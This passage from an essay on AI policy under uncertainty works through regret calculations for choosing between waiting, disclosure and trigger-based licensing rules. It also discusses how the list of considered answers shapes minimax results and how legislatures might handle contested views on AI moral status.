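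A legislature can reasonably bet on weaker evidence when the bet is easy to reverse. Suppose it passes no rule but, if the technology proves dangerous, would notice its mistake and switch to licensing after a fifth of the avoidable harm had occurred. Its regret in the dangerous world would then be 16 instead of 80. At a 30 percent chance of danger, its expected regret would be 4.8, compared with 8 for the trigger rule, so it should wait. This is the strongest argument for leaving a technology alone at first, but it fails when the first serious mistake is a catastrophe or when nobody can recall a released model.

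A rule can also hold up because being wrong about the contested question would do little harm. A law that stops AI systems from serving as company directors does very little harm even if some system turns out to be a person, and legislators can repeal it, so they can pass it without first settling what consciousness is.

### Deciding which answers are serious

A critic could say that hedging is still a bet, only a hidden one, because a rule is robust across a list of possible answers and whoever writes the list decides whose fears matter. An example studied by Che and colleagues shows how much the choice of list can affect the result. Someone who is 50 percent confident in a claim gets one piece of evidence that might be anything from worthless to conclusive, and the rule with the smallest maximum regret is to move to 75 percent. If an analyst dismisses the possibility that the evidence is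 less than 70 percent reliable, the same method gives 85 percent, though the evidence hasn't changed.

Critics are right that a hedged rule depends on which answers its drafters considered, but this objection applies even more to a legislature that commits to one answer, since it excludes all the others. Drafters who hedge can fairly be blamed for presenting the result as neutral. They can avoid this by publishing the answers they left out, with their reasons, and by working out how likely an omitted answer would have to be to change their choice of rule.

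Strict rules might leave a few companies in control of AI, an outcome with payoffs of −10 for disclosure and −30 for the trigger rule in the earlier example. If the probabilities of the other two worlds stay in a ratio of 70 to 30, the trigger rule has a higher expected value than disclosure until the probability of this third world reaches about 30 percent. People who put that probability at 2 percent and at 20 percent can therefore disagree about whether the risk is serious and still vote for the trigger rule.

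The calculation is less helpful when the omitted view answers a moral question. People who think AI systems could never matter morally won't accept a probability for the opposite view, and people who think they already do will regard leaving their view out as the whole injustice. A legislature has to vote on whether to include such a view, and it should hold that vote separately from the vote on the rule so that people can see what their representatives ruled out.
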